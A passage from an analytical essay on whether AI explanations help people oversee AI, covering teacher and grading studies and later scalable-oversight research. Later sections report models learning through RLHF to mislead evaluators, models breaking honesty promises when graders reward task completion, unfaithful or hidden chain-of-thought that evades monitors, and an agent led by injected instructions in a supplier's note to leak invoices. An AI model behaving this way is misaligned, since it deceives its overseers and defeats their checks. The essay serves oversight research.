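People without AI also misjudged 52% to 54% of the messages that the AI got wrong, so the over-reliance rates overstate the AI's effect. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised the tutors' error rate on these messages by 14 percentage points, and seeing the answer with written reasons raised it by 23. For the online participants, the increases were 22 and 26 points. Written reasons added to the errors, but much of the 75% rate comes from the difficulty of the messages. The tutors' 52% error rate without AI is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question, so they had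 no reliable answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

These averages can also be used to estimate sensitivity (d′), a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Unaided, people's judgements matched the AI's right answers more often than its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.65. It falls to about 0.4 when people saw only the AI's answer, and to about 0.35 when they also saw written reasons. These figures are rough because each person saw only four wrong answers in each version, but they don't suggest that the reasons helped people spot mistakes.

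Written reasons reduced errors by about 3 points when the AI was right and increased them by about 6 when it was wrong. If those effects held for each message, reasons would lower accuracy with any AI that was right less than about two-thirds of the time. The researchers arranged for the AI's first five answers in each version to be correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it. This may have made people more likely to follow its later mistakes.

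Explanations also take time. People took 6 or 7 seconds to judge a message alone or with the AI's answer, and 10 to 12 seconds with an explanation as well. Because judging with the explanation took longer than doing the task alone, the explanation could not have made checking less work, which is what Fok and Weld expect of a useful explanation. Chen and colleagues ask whether busy teachers, marking late at night, would skip the explanation and follow the AI.

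The tutors rejected the AI's right answers more often than the online participants did, and were less accurate overall (71.2% against 74.7%). Chen and colleagues describe this as a paradox of expertise, in which experienced people trust their own judgement too much. But the tutors had a mean age of 22, and without AI they were no more accurate than the online participants, whose mean age was 39. The experiment shows that young tutors were more sceptical of the AI, but provides little evidence about teachers with decades of practice. The tutors' scepticism also helped them make fewer errors when the AI was wrong. Anyone who accepted every AI answer would have scored 80%, better than either group in any version of the experiment.

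### Reasons beside a grade

Grading an essay takes much longer than judging one sentence of praise, so explanations could save more work. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert graders saw a language model's scores and explanations. Their agreement with the reference scores rose from 0.71 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. The AI alone reached 0.73, so this is one of the few cases in which people and an AI together did better than either alone. Novice graders improved too. The graders rated the scores and explanations almost equally helpful, but because they saw both, the study doesn't show whether the explanations caused the improvement.

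*The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, a summary of another study by the software company Claire Labs, reports that educators who saw written explanations of an AI's grading gave students better feedback than those who had no AI or saw only highlighted words. They were also much more satisfied, but their grades were not significantly more accurate. Written explanations may give teachers useful sentences for their comments without improving their grading.

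Teachers may also hesitate to overrule an AI. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports a randomised experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, who were more likely to let an unfairly harsh grade stand when an AI had given it than when another teacher had. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the experiment tested the common reassurance that a human will check the AI's work.

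That comparison isolates the effect of believing that the grade came from an AI. It does not show whether giving reasons for the grade would make teachers more or less willing to correct it. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an entry in the AEA RCT Registry of randomised trials, describes an online experiment on how context and explanations affect teachers' use of AI grades. In October 2025 the entry still listed the experiment as in development.

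### Explanations in a teacher's own terms

Teachers often have to plan lessons for a group instead of marking one piece of work. In *Explainable AI for Unsupervised Machine Learning*, Feldman-Maggor, Nazaretsky and Alexandron studied a dashboard that groups pupils with similar patterns of right and wrong answers. In one activity with 13 questions on stoichiometry, the calculation of quantities in chemical reactions, the software found four groups. The explanation, a form of feature importance, ranked the questions that most affected pupils' placement in each group.

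In a 2024 pilot, software sorted pupils into groups and explained the sorting with a chart that ranked the questions. The same four questions (9, 6, 8 and 5) ranked highest for two of the groups, but pupils in one group had mostly answered them correctly, while pupils in the other had mostly got three of the four wrong. The ranking accurately described how the software had sorted the pupils, but a teacher could not tell from it alone which group needed help. Most of the 12 science teachers interviewed accepted the explanations, but some wanted them presented differently. One asked the researchers to replace the chart with a sentence stating that most pupils in the group had answered a question correctly and most pupils in the other groups had not.

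An explanation in the terms of the subject might be that these pupils can balance an equation but can't convert grams into moles. A chemistry teacher knows from this what to teach next, and can check it against the pupils' answers. A larger study, *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* (Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues, 2025), tested several kinds of explanation on 41 chemistry teachers. The teachers found explanations based on subject knowledge easier to understand than those based on data. Teachers who understood the explanations better also tended to trust the AI more and accept more of its recommendations.

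This is good evidence for the third premise, that people understand the explanation, and it suggests that professionals best understand explanations written in their own terms. But a teacher who accepts every recommendation, including the wrong ones, would score highest on acceptance. The melanoma rationales also used professional language, and they persuaded lay people of wrong diagnoses. The correlations don't show whether understanding produces trust or whether teachers who already trust a system report understanding it better. The teachers' views on teaching and their hopes of a lighter workload also affected acceptance, and neither depends on whether a recommendation is right.

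Teachers may want explanations least when an AI performs badly. In *Feedback, Control, or Explanations?*, Szymanski, Ooge and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers about an AI that writes distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question. The teachers valued the AI's explanations when its suggestions were good. When the suggestions were poor, they wanted more context instead of an explanation of how the AI worked. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2025) report in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics* that the teachers preferred to rely on their own expertise in these cases.

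This is reasonable for teachers who can recognise a bad distractor on sight. If an option is absurd or accidentally correct, they don't need to know why the AI proposed it. The feature these teachers liked most let them send feedback to improve the AI. Their interest in explanations was close to a developer's, whereas the argument that explanations protect users is about people who can't yet tell when a suggestion is bad.

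### Two explanations of one prediction

Even an explanation in familiar terms depends on the method that produced it. In *Trusting the Explainers*, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to predict which students would pass in each of nine university courses, using records of how they watched videos and attempted quizzes. They then explained the same predictions with LIME and SHAP. The list of important features depended more on the method than on the course. In two courses, the number of different quiz problems a student had attempted was an important sign of failure under SHAP, but neutral or a sign of success under LIME.

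An invented example shows how two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a model gives students a 90% chance of passing if they have watched at least half of the videos or tried at least half of the quizzes, and a 20% chance otherwise. One student has watched 80% of the videos and tried 90% of the quizzes. The model gives all of LIME's altered copies of this student the same 90%, so videos and quizzes both get an importance of zero. SHAP compares this student with one who has done neither, and shares out the 70-point difference:

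| Order | Credit to videos | Credit to quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, then quizzes | 70 points | 0 |
| Quizzes, then videos | 0 | 70 points |
| Average | 35 points | 35 points |

LIME's zeros mean that a small change in this student's habits would not alter the prediction. SHAP's 35 points mean that the two habits together explain why the student's prediction is higher than that of someone who did nothing. A teacher might conclude that videos don't matter after seeing only LIME's result, or that they matter a great deal after seeing only SHAP's.

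Swamy and colleagues interviewed 26 university educators, five of them in a pilot. They showed each of the other 21 educators three unlabelled explanations of the predictions for each of two courses. One explanation came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers had deliberately made the third one wrong by swapping signs of passing with signs of failing.

In one course, 5 of 11 educators trusted the spoiled explanation most, and in another, 4 of 10 did. Only 3 of the 21 chose the same method for both courses. The researchers suggest that educators picked whichever explanation fitted their beliefs about what makes students succeed. The evidence for this is weak, because the features educators had chosen beforehand matched their preferred explanation only about a quarter of the time. Some educators may have been unable to tell good explanations from bad ones.

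Even so, 18 of the 21 drew at least one idea for improving a course from the results, such as spreading quiz problems more evenly or shortening the videos. This is weak evidence that the results were useful, since experienced educators can find a sensible lesson in almost any chart about their students, and nobody tested whether the changes would help. Some also struggled to distinguish prediction from cause. Time spent on videos may help a model predict who will pass, but that doesn't mean making students watch more would help them pass.

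### Letting trainee teachers question a diagnosis

An explanation that responds to a teacher's own judgement may be easier to test than a fixed ranking. For *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven working teachers before building such an explanation. All wanted to know the reasons for an AI's assessment of a pupil, and six said they would challenge an assessment that conflicted with their own.

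The system estimates how well a pupil has mastered each topic in a maths test and explains its estimates in two ways. A contrastive explanation shows what the estimate would be if the pupil's answers had been different. In one example, a pupil who gets question 1 right and questions 2 and 3 wrong has an estimated mastery of 40%. If the pupil had got question 2 right instead of question 1, the estimate would be 34%, so question 1 carries more weight. A counterfactual explanation starts from the teacher's own estimate. If the AI estimates 52% and the teacher thinks 34% is closer, the system shows that a pupil at 34% would probably have got all three questions wrong. The teacher can compare that prediction with the pupil's actual answers.

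Twenty-one trainee teachers in China estimated pupils' mastery before and after an introduction to the system. For the second test, seven had no tool, seven had statistics such as question difficulty, and seven had both the statistics and the explanations.

| Help in the second test | Fall in average error (on a scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.013 |
| Statistics | 0.033 |
| Statistics and explanations | 0.063 |

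Only the group with explanations improved significantly on its own earlier results. However, showing that the explanations helped would require a difference between the groups, and the differences found could easily be due to chance. The comparison may also understate the effect, because all 21 trainees had explored the full system, including its explanations, before the second test.

A larger problem is that the researchers judged the trainees' diagnoses against estimates from the same kind of model that runs the system. Nobody can observe a pupil's mastery directly, so they applied the model to a longer record of about 25 questions per topic, and checked that its estimates rose and fell with the pupils' scores. But a trainee who moved towards the AI's diagnosis would usually move towards these estimates too, even where both were wrong about the pupil. The experiment therefore can't show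 whether trainees judged pupils better or only agreed more with the AI.

The trainees' comments are somewhat encouraging. One had put a pupil's mastery at 30%, saw that this would mean the pupil got everything wrong, and began to doubt the estimate. Others misunderstood the counterfactual at first and thought that entering their own estimate changed the AI's conclusion. Trainees can check the explanation in principle, but they need practice before they can use it.

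### What has happened in classrooms

Very little evidence from real schools isolates the effect of explanations on teaching or pupils' results. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, followed 19 teachers in Washington State who used an AI to grade work in 33 classrooms. Pupils submitted 936 pieces of work, and the AI gave a score and written comments for each piece it graded.

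Many teachers treated the comments as a useful first draft but distrusted the scores. The AI marked some of one teacher's pupils out of 20 on an assessment worth 10, and took points off for things not in another teacher's marking criteria. Of the 13 teachers who answered a survey, 57% found the comments clear and useful, while 18% found them wrong or misleading. Some pupils asked their English teacher why the comments were so positive when the score was low. Pupils could notice that contradiction without knowing how to mark, but they needed the teacher to say which part was right. Every class received comments, so the pilot can't show what difference they made.

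Larger studies have examined automated feedback and predictions rather than explanations. Tian and colleagues cite a randomised trial with more than 1,100 instructors on an online programming course, in which software analysed the instructors' lessons and gave them feedback. Instructors who received the feedback built on students' ideas 13% more often. This is good evidence that automated feedback can change teaching, but the instructors were not deciding whether to accept a recommendation. On early-warning systems, a student thesis by Blankestijn (2021) cites a 2019 study by Herodotou and colleagues, which reported better learning outcomes where teachers used predictions of which students would fail. The study does not show what explaining those predictions would have added.

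To test whether explanations change which pupils teachers help and how those pupils do, researchers would have to give some schools warnings alone and others the same warnings with explanations. Even without such a trial, *Explainable AI in education* (Bellas, Ooge and colleagues, 2025), a report prepared for the European Commission, presents explanations as practical support for human oversight in schools. It also notes that the EU's AI Act does not explicitly require AI to be explainable.

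Borchers and colleagues cite a study in which explanations made students engage more with recommended learning material and succeed more often. In their own interviews, six American middle-school pupils tried designs for a maths practice app that showed how well they had mastered each skill. When the designs showed only this, pupils tended to choose exercises on their weakest skills. When they also showed how much mastery might rise or fall after the next problem, pupils leaned towards skills they had nearly mastered, and several wanted to avoid any exercise that might lower a score. The added information changed what pupils would practise, but perhaps not in the way a teacher would have wanted.

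## Can non-experts oversee advanced AI through its explanations?

Most of the doctors and teachers in these experiments could have done the work without the AI, though less accurately, but many people now ask AI to do work they couldn't do at all. Suppose the manager of a small charity asks an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps on its own, to write a payroll program. The agent returns several thousand lines of code and a page of reasons to think the program is correct. The manager can't read code but has to decide whether to use the program to pay 60 people.

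In explanation-based oversight, a person accepts, rejects or stops an AI's work based on the reasons the AI gives. A non-expert overseer, such as a manager, is responsible for accepting or stopping work they could not do themselves. The EU's AI Act requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, but as AI takes on harder work, fewer people will be competent to judge it.

### The five premises for someone who could not do the work

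All five premises of the protective argument are harder to satisfy in the manager's case.

1. **The explanation bears on whether the work is right.** The AI under review writes the explanation. If it has miscalculated overtime without noticing, it will report that overtime is correct.
2. **The person reads it.** Serious failures are rare. A manager who has approved 30 updates without trouble has little reason to study the explanation of the next one.
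3. **The person understands it.** The manager can follow the sentence "the program deducts pension contributions before tax", but can't tell whether the code does that.
4. **The person judges right and wrong work differently because of it.** The sepsis doctors caught unsafe doses by comparing them with their own. The manager has no program to compare, and is closer to the lay people whom written rationales misled about moles.
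5. **The person acts on that judgement.** It is hard to act on a vague doubt. If the manager rejects the program, the charity has no payroll, and the manager can't tell the agent what to fix.

Experience may not teach the manager which explanations to trust, either. Employees complain about a wrong payslip within days, but a mistake in pension contributions can go unnoticed for years. People in this position tend to rely on other signs of quality. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies of users who took a fluent style or citations as evidence of accuracy, and of experienced developers who assumed code was correct because it passed its tests.

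### Training that rewards convincing answers

AI developers can unintentionally make such signs less reliable. They often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If the raters overlook some kind of mistake, the training won't discourage it.

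In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. They compared two small language models before and after RLHF. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, which ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to assess. The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one with ratings from the same kind of task and one with general ratings of chatbots.

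| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after training, so nearly all of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators had not put in less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

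The trained model invented statistics that convinced evaluators, and it argued consistently for wrong answers where the earlier version had sometimes contradicted itself. Contradictions were among the few flaws that lay readers noticed in the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues. The trained model's programs were harder to read than the earlier version's and better at passing the simple tests that evaluators wrote. One passed every test the evaluators tried but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3%.

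These were small models from before 2025, and the time limits were tight. Reading one of the passages in full would take about fifteen minutes, so the evaluators couldn't have checked an answer thoroughly in three. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how careful experts would do, but a fairly good one for people who have to rely on the argument. The programming experiment also used no human ratings during training. The researchers had noticed that evaluators relied on simple tests, so they rewarded the model for writing programs that passed the two simplest.

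When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models misled evaluators far less often. Developers now do this wherever a computer can check the answer. Rewarding correctness reduces the pressure on models to be convincing, but it creates a different problem.

### Judging the work and judging the aims

A model that is rewarded for correct results may learn to do what its developers want, or it may instead learn to do whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, rewards. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

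An overseer who can check all the work doesn't much need to know what kind of model produced it. If the manager works out a payslip by hand and gets the same figure as the agent's payroll program, the payslip is right whatever the agent was trying to do. A good argument is enough to judge an output when the reader can test the argument. But the manager can redo only a few payslips, and has to assume that the agent took equal care with the parts of the program nobody would look at. That assumption is about the agent's aims, and no argument for the program's correctness supports it, because an agent that aimed only to pass the manager's check would offer the same argument. The manager would need a faithful report of what the agent was trying to do.

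Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this aim through behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used early and late versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved during a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor.

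| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions of the model broke the promise less often in the second case, when its leaders wanted the task finished, and the gap between the two cases grew from 16 percentage points to 78 over the training run. A model that followed its leaders' wishes would have broken the promise more often in that case. A person who knew only that the late version kept its promise 91% of the time in the second case could easily have thought it honest.

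Companies give models safety training before release, so these rates don't describe the public version of o3. The researchers limit their claims to coding tasks, and the trend varied between evaluations. The result still shows that good behaviour can depend on a model's prediction of what its grader wants.

An overseer reading the late version's reasoning would often have learned this, because that reasoning often included the choice the model was making. Reasoning was less reliable in other tests. Two versions of o3 reasoned about their graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

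### Reading the model's own reasoning

Reasoning models such as o3 write out a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, argues that this text offers a rare chance to notice bad intentions. The paper says that a model needs the text as working memory on hard tasks, because its network can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to write something down. On easier tasks, it often writes out its reasoning anyway. Models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

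The chance to oversee models through their written reasoning depends on how developers build and train them. Training that rewards harmless-looking reasoning could teach a model to hide its intentions, and new designs could let models do more of their reasoning internally. Korbak and colleagues also warn that when a task doesn't require thinking aloud, innocent reasoning is not strong evidence that a model is safe. In practice, another AI system usually reads the reasoning and flags problems. The charity's manager would be relying on that system and might never see the reasoning, since developers are reluctant to release it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, explain that competitors could train their own models on the text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information missing from the final answer.

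Reasoning can be readable and still misrepresent its source. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways this happens:

- The model settles on an answer first and then writes a justification for it.
- The model needs to write the text in order to compute its answer, but the words don't describe the computation.
- The model hides information in its choice of words or their order.

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning in three ways. They add a cue that sways the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. They alter the reasoning to see whether performance suffers, and they reword it while keeping its meaning to see whether performance suffers then too.

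*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, is among the evidence Korbak and colleagues cite that a model's written reasoning is an incomplete record of its thinking. The models in *What Would Falsify It?* also rarely mentioned the added sentence that had swayed them, and *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning on ordinary questions with no planted cue.

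*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the best grounds for optimism. It found that models' explanations make their behaviour easier to predict, and that a model's own explanations help more than those written by other, stronger models. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

In about 6% to 9% of cases in the same study, though, explanations from the commercial models misled all five of the AI models making the predictions. One such explanation came from GPT-5.2, which had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved, so the men died both times. Nobody could have found this inconsistency by reading the first explanation alone.

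The newest evidence suggests that some models are becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a second model tried to infer what had influenced Astra or what it had done. Monitors that read only the model's reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes almost none. In two of the tests, the gap remained even when the reasoning was long. An added influence shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale". In one of the two, on health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. The explanation a user sees can therefore become more faithful even as the reasoning behind it becomes less faithful.

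OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Fewer flags are slightly ambiguous evidence of better alignment when a model is also harder to monitor, although monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol.

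The decline may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training can make models' reasoning more useful to monitors, including in models where it had deteriorated. The paper does not establish whether the gains survive further training. Outsiders would also struggle to follow the trend. Davies and Bearman consider five measures necessary and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes all of them.

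### What people catch when they oversee agents

Most people who oversee an agent see a record of its steps, a summary and a finished product. Three experiments from 2026 tested how many mistakes they notice.

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who could program in Python completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Beginners fixed 17% of the mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but someone who can't program at all would presumably do worse than the beginners.

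Showing an agent's work more clearly may help people find errors faster without helping them find more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of a web-searching agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested it found errors faster, but their judgements were hardly more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed errors. In the researchers' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. Twelve people are too few to measure a small gain in accuracy, but the rise in misplaced confidence matches what Dissanayake and colleagues found.

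Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had better results with a narrower question in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the action are both allowed.

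Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. The facts came from a recorder that logged the agent's actions, not the agent's own account of them.

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
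| User's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| Same facts, organised to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The further improvement from organising them could be due to chance, and the researchers treat the whole analysis as exploratory. The result is still encouraging for non-experts, because the volunteers only had to compare the agent's actions with an instruction in plain English. The charity's manager could do the same with an instruction such as "don't send salaries outside the charity". The log would help much less in deciding whether the program calculates tax correctly.

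### Fifty harmful outputs in 10,000

Half of the requests in that experiment were unsafe, whereas serious failures in real use are rare. Suppose an organisation's AI produces 10,000 outputs, of which 50 are harmful. A reviewer catches 30% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

harmful outputs caught = 50 × 0.30 = 15

false alarms = 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

share of flags that are real = 15 ÷ (15 + 498) ≈ 3%

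The reviewer misses 35 of the 50 harmful outputs, and about 33 of every 34 flags are false alarms. This reviewer is fairly good by the standards of the experiments, with a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.1, well above that of the used-car buyers. The share of real flags is low mainly because harmful outputs are rare. With Hossain and colleagues' best display, a reviewer would catch about 38 of the 50, but the display's users also refused 14% of safe requests, which would mean about 1,410 false alarms. Again, only about 3% of the flags would be real.

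A flag that is right 3% of the time can still be useful. The reviewer has reduced 10,000 outputs to 513, which an expert could examine, and harmful outputs are about six times as common among them as in the whole set. Even without an expert, flagging would be worthwhile if missing a harmful output did more damage than 33 false alarms. But people who find that nearly all their flags are wrong have good reason to flag less.

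Now suppose the AI adds persuasive explanations. The reviewer is as good as before at telling harmful outputs from safe ones, but is readier to approve everything, so false alarms fall from 5% to 2% of safe outputs. The reviewer then catches about 17.5% of the harmful outputs.

| Reviewer | Harmful outputs caught | False alarms | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 15 of 50 | 498 | 94.7% |
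| With persuasive explanations | about 9 of 50 | 199 | 97.6% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 50 | 0 | 99.5% |

Accuracy rises as oversight weakens, and is highest when the reviewer does nothing. An organisation that chose explanations by their effect on average accuracy would therefore choose those that made its reviewers most compliant. An AI that is right 99.5% of the time is far above the break-even point for the melanoma rationales, but the organisation employs reviewers to catch its errors in the other 0.5% of cases.

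### Whether results from clinics and schools carry over

The experiments with doctors, teachers and lay people could underestimate how well people can oversee advanced AI. Many of the explanations tested came from GPT-4V or older systems, and newer models may explain themselves better. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which reasoning models disclosed what had influenced them substantially more often than models without reasoning training.

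Better explanations of right answers would help, but a model that writes better can also argue more persuasively for wrong answers. GPT-5.1's rationales did not help the used-car buyers override more wrong recommendations. Newer models also do not always reveal more of their reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra is one that does not.

The objection is more persuasive when it concerns the number of errors. If a newer model reduces harmful outputs from 50 to 10, a reviewer who approves everything lets 10 through, compared with the 35 that the older model's reviewer missed. People would be safer with the newer model and no oversight than with the older model and its reviewer. This argument is strong when errors are accidents, but much weaker when a model behaves well only because it expects to be checked, since its low error count would then depend on the checking.

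Organisations can also train their overseers and arrange them in teams. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 28% of the hidden mistakes in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions turned out. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the gain could have come from practice. Overseers' alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed half of the hidden mistakes that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That figure comes from six people, but it is a bad sign for work where thousands of correct outputs come between failures.

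If five reviewers each independently caught 30% of harmful outputs, together they would catch 83%, or about 42 of the 50, but they would also raise about 2,250 false alarms. They would catch fewer if they all read the same persuasive explanation, because many would miss the same outputs. To avoid this, they would need different evidence, or help from other AI systems that criticise the work or debate it.

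Most of the experiments lasted an hour or less, whereas an overseer may work with one system for years. Over that time people could learn its weaknesses, as Berger and colleagues' results on outcome feedback suggest, but they could also stop checking its work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give agents permission to act, cautions that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. One user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described checking an AI's work at first, then leaving it alone once the work seemed good.

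A trial lasting months could show which tendency is stronger. The organisers would have to plant known errors in the work, because otherwise they couldn't count the errors that every overseer missed. But overseers would get feedback from planted errors that they rarely get from real failures, so they might do better in the trial than in an ordinary office.

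## Other ways to help a person judge work beyond their expertise

The charity manager's only account of the payroll program comes from the agent that wrote it. Researchers who study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, have tried to give people in this position better ways to judge the work. A second AI can oppose or criticise the first, developers can train the first to write work that is easier to check, and a computer can check some kinds of work.

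### Debate

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and try to expose the flaws in each other's case before a judge who knows less than they do. They assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If the agent told the manager that its program deducts pension contributions before tax, an opponent could produce a payslip from the program that shows them deducted after tax. The manager could read that payslip even though they could not have predicted it from the code.

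Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories they were not allowed to read. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo that could read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked every quotation that matched the text. People chose the right answer 88% of the time after these debates, compared with 60% with no help and 78% with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while a more persuasive single adviser made them less accurate.

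These judges could understand the text, though, and only lacked access to it. The marked quotations also gave them facts they could rely on. The manager, by contrast, could read every line of the payroll program and still not understand it.

A second 2024 study, by Kenton and colleagues, used weaker language models as judges on a much wider range of tasks. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly when nobody hid information from them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, add that an opponent did not consistently make judges more accurate when the AI under review could choose which answer to defend. Judges did better with an opponent when that AI was wrong, and worse when it was right.

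Later experiments again used human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 after questioning either two opposing copies of GPT-4o or one adviser. Half of the judges held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptics. Recchia's team gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and let them chat with GPT-3.5. Half first read the model's arguments for both answers. Carro's team recruited 507 people for a five-condition experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technical subjects such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules).

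| Experiment | Final accuracy, both sides heard | Final accuracy, one adviser | How often the adviser was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 88% | 78% | 50% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% | 60.0% | about 50% |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.8% | about 50% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 73% | 69% | 75% |

The 4-point difference in the last row could be due to chance, and neither group did better than the AI alone. Carro's judges began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the researchers had balanced people with true and false beliefs about each subject. Debate raised their accuracy by 16 points, while the adviser did not raise it. But the two final scores are only 9 points apart, which is not much with roughly 100 people in each condition. The best results, 65.3% correct compared with 45.8% before the debate, came from combining the votes of several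 people who had read the same debate and giving more weight to confident votes. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

### Why the adviser's accuracy matters

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak rival for debate, since someone who always believed it would score 50%. Real assistants do better than that. The figures from Rahman and colleagues make it possible to estimate how much this matters. People ended up agreeing with the adviser about 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, so they rejected 37% of its wrong answers. If A is the adviser's accuracy, one adviser does as well as the debate when:

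0.84 × A + 0.37 × (1 − A) = 0.70

This gives an A of about 70%. If the adviser were right more often than that, people would make more correct decisions if they heard only one side, assuming they responded to it in the same way. The adviser in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues was right 75% of the time, which may be why they found no overall gain from showing both sides.

Average accuracy is again a poor measure of how well an overseer catches wrong answers. People with one adviser accepted 63% of its wrong answers, while people who heard a debate chose the wrong answer 30% of the time. Recchia's participants were also more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong if they had read both arguments. But judges who pick the wrong side of 30% of debates will reject a lot of good work, which is a serious problem where failures are rare.

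Hearing the other side should undo one-sided persuasion when the persuasion comes from style. A person with one adviser has to decide whether its argument is convincing enough, so fluency pushes them towards yes. A person who hears two equally fluent arguments only has to decide which is more convincing, and the fluency cancels out. In the bell-curve model behind sensitivity (d′), the accuracy of someone choosing between two arguments is:

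accuracy = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

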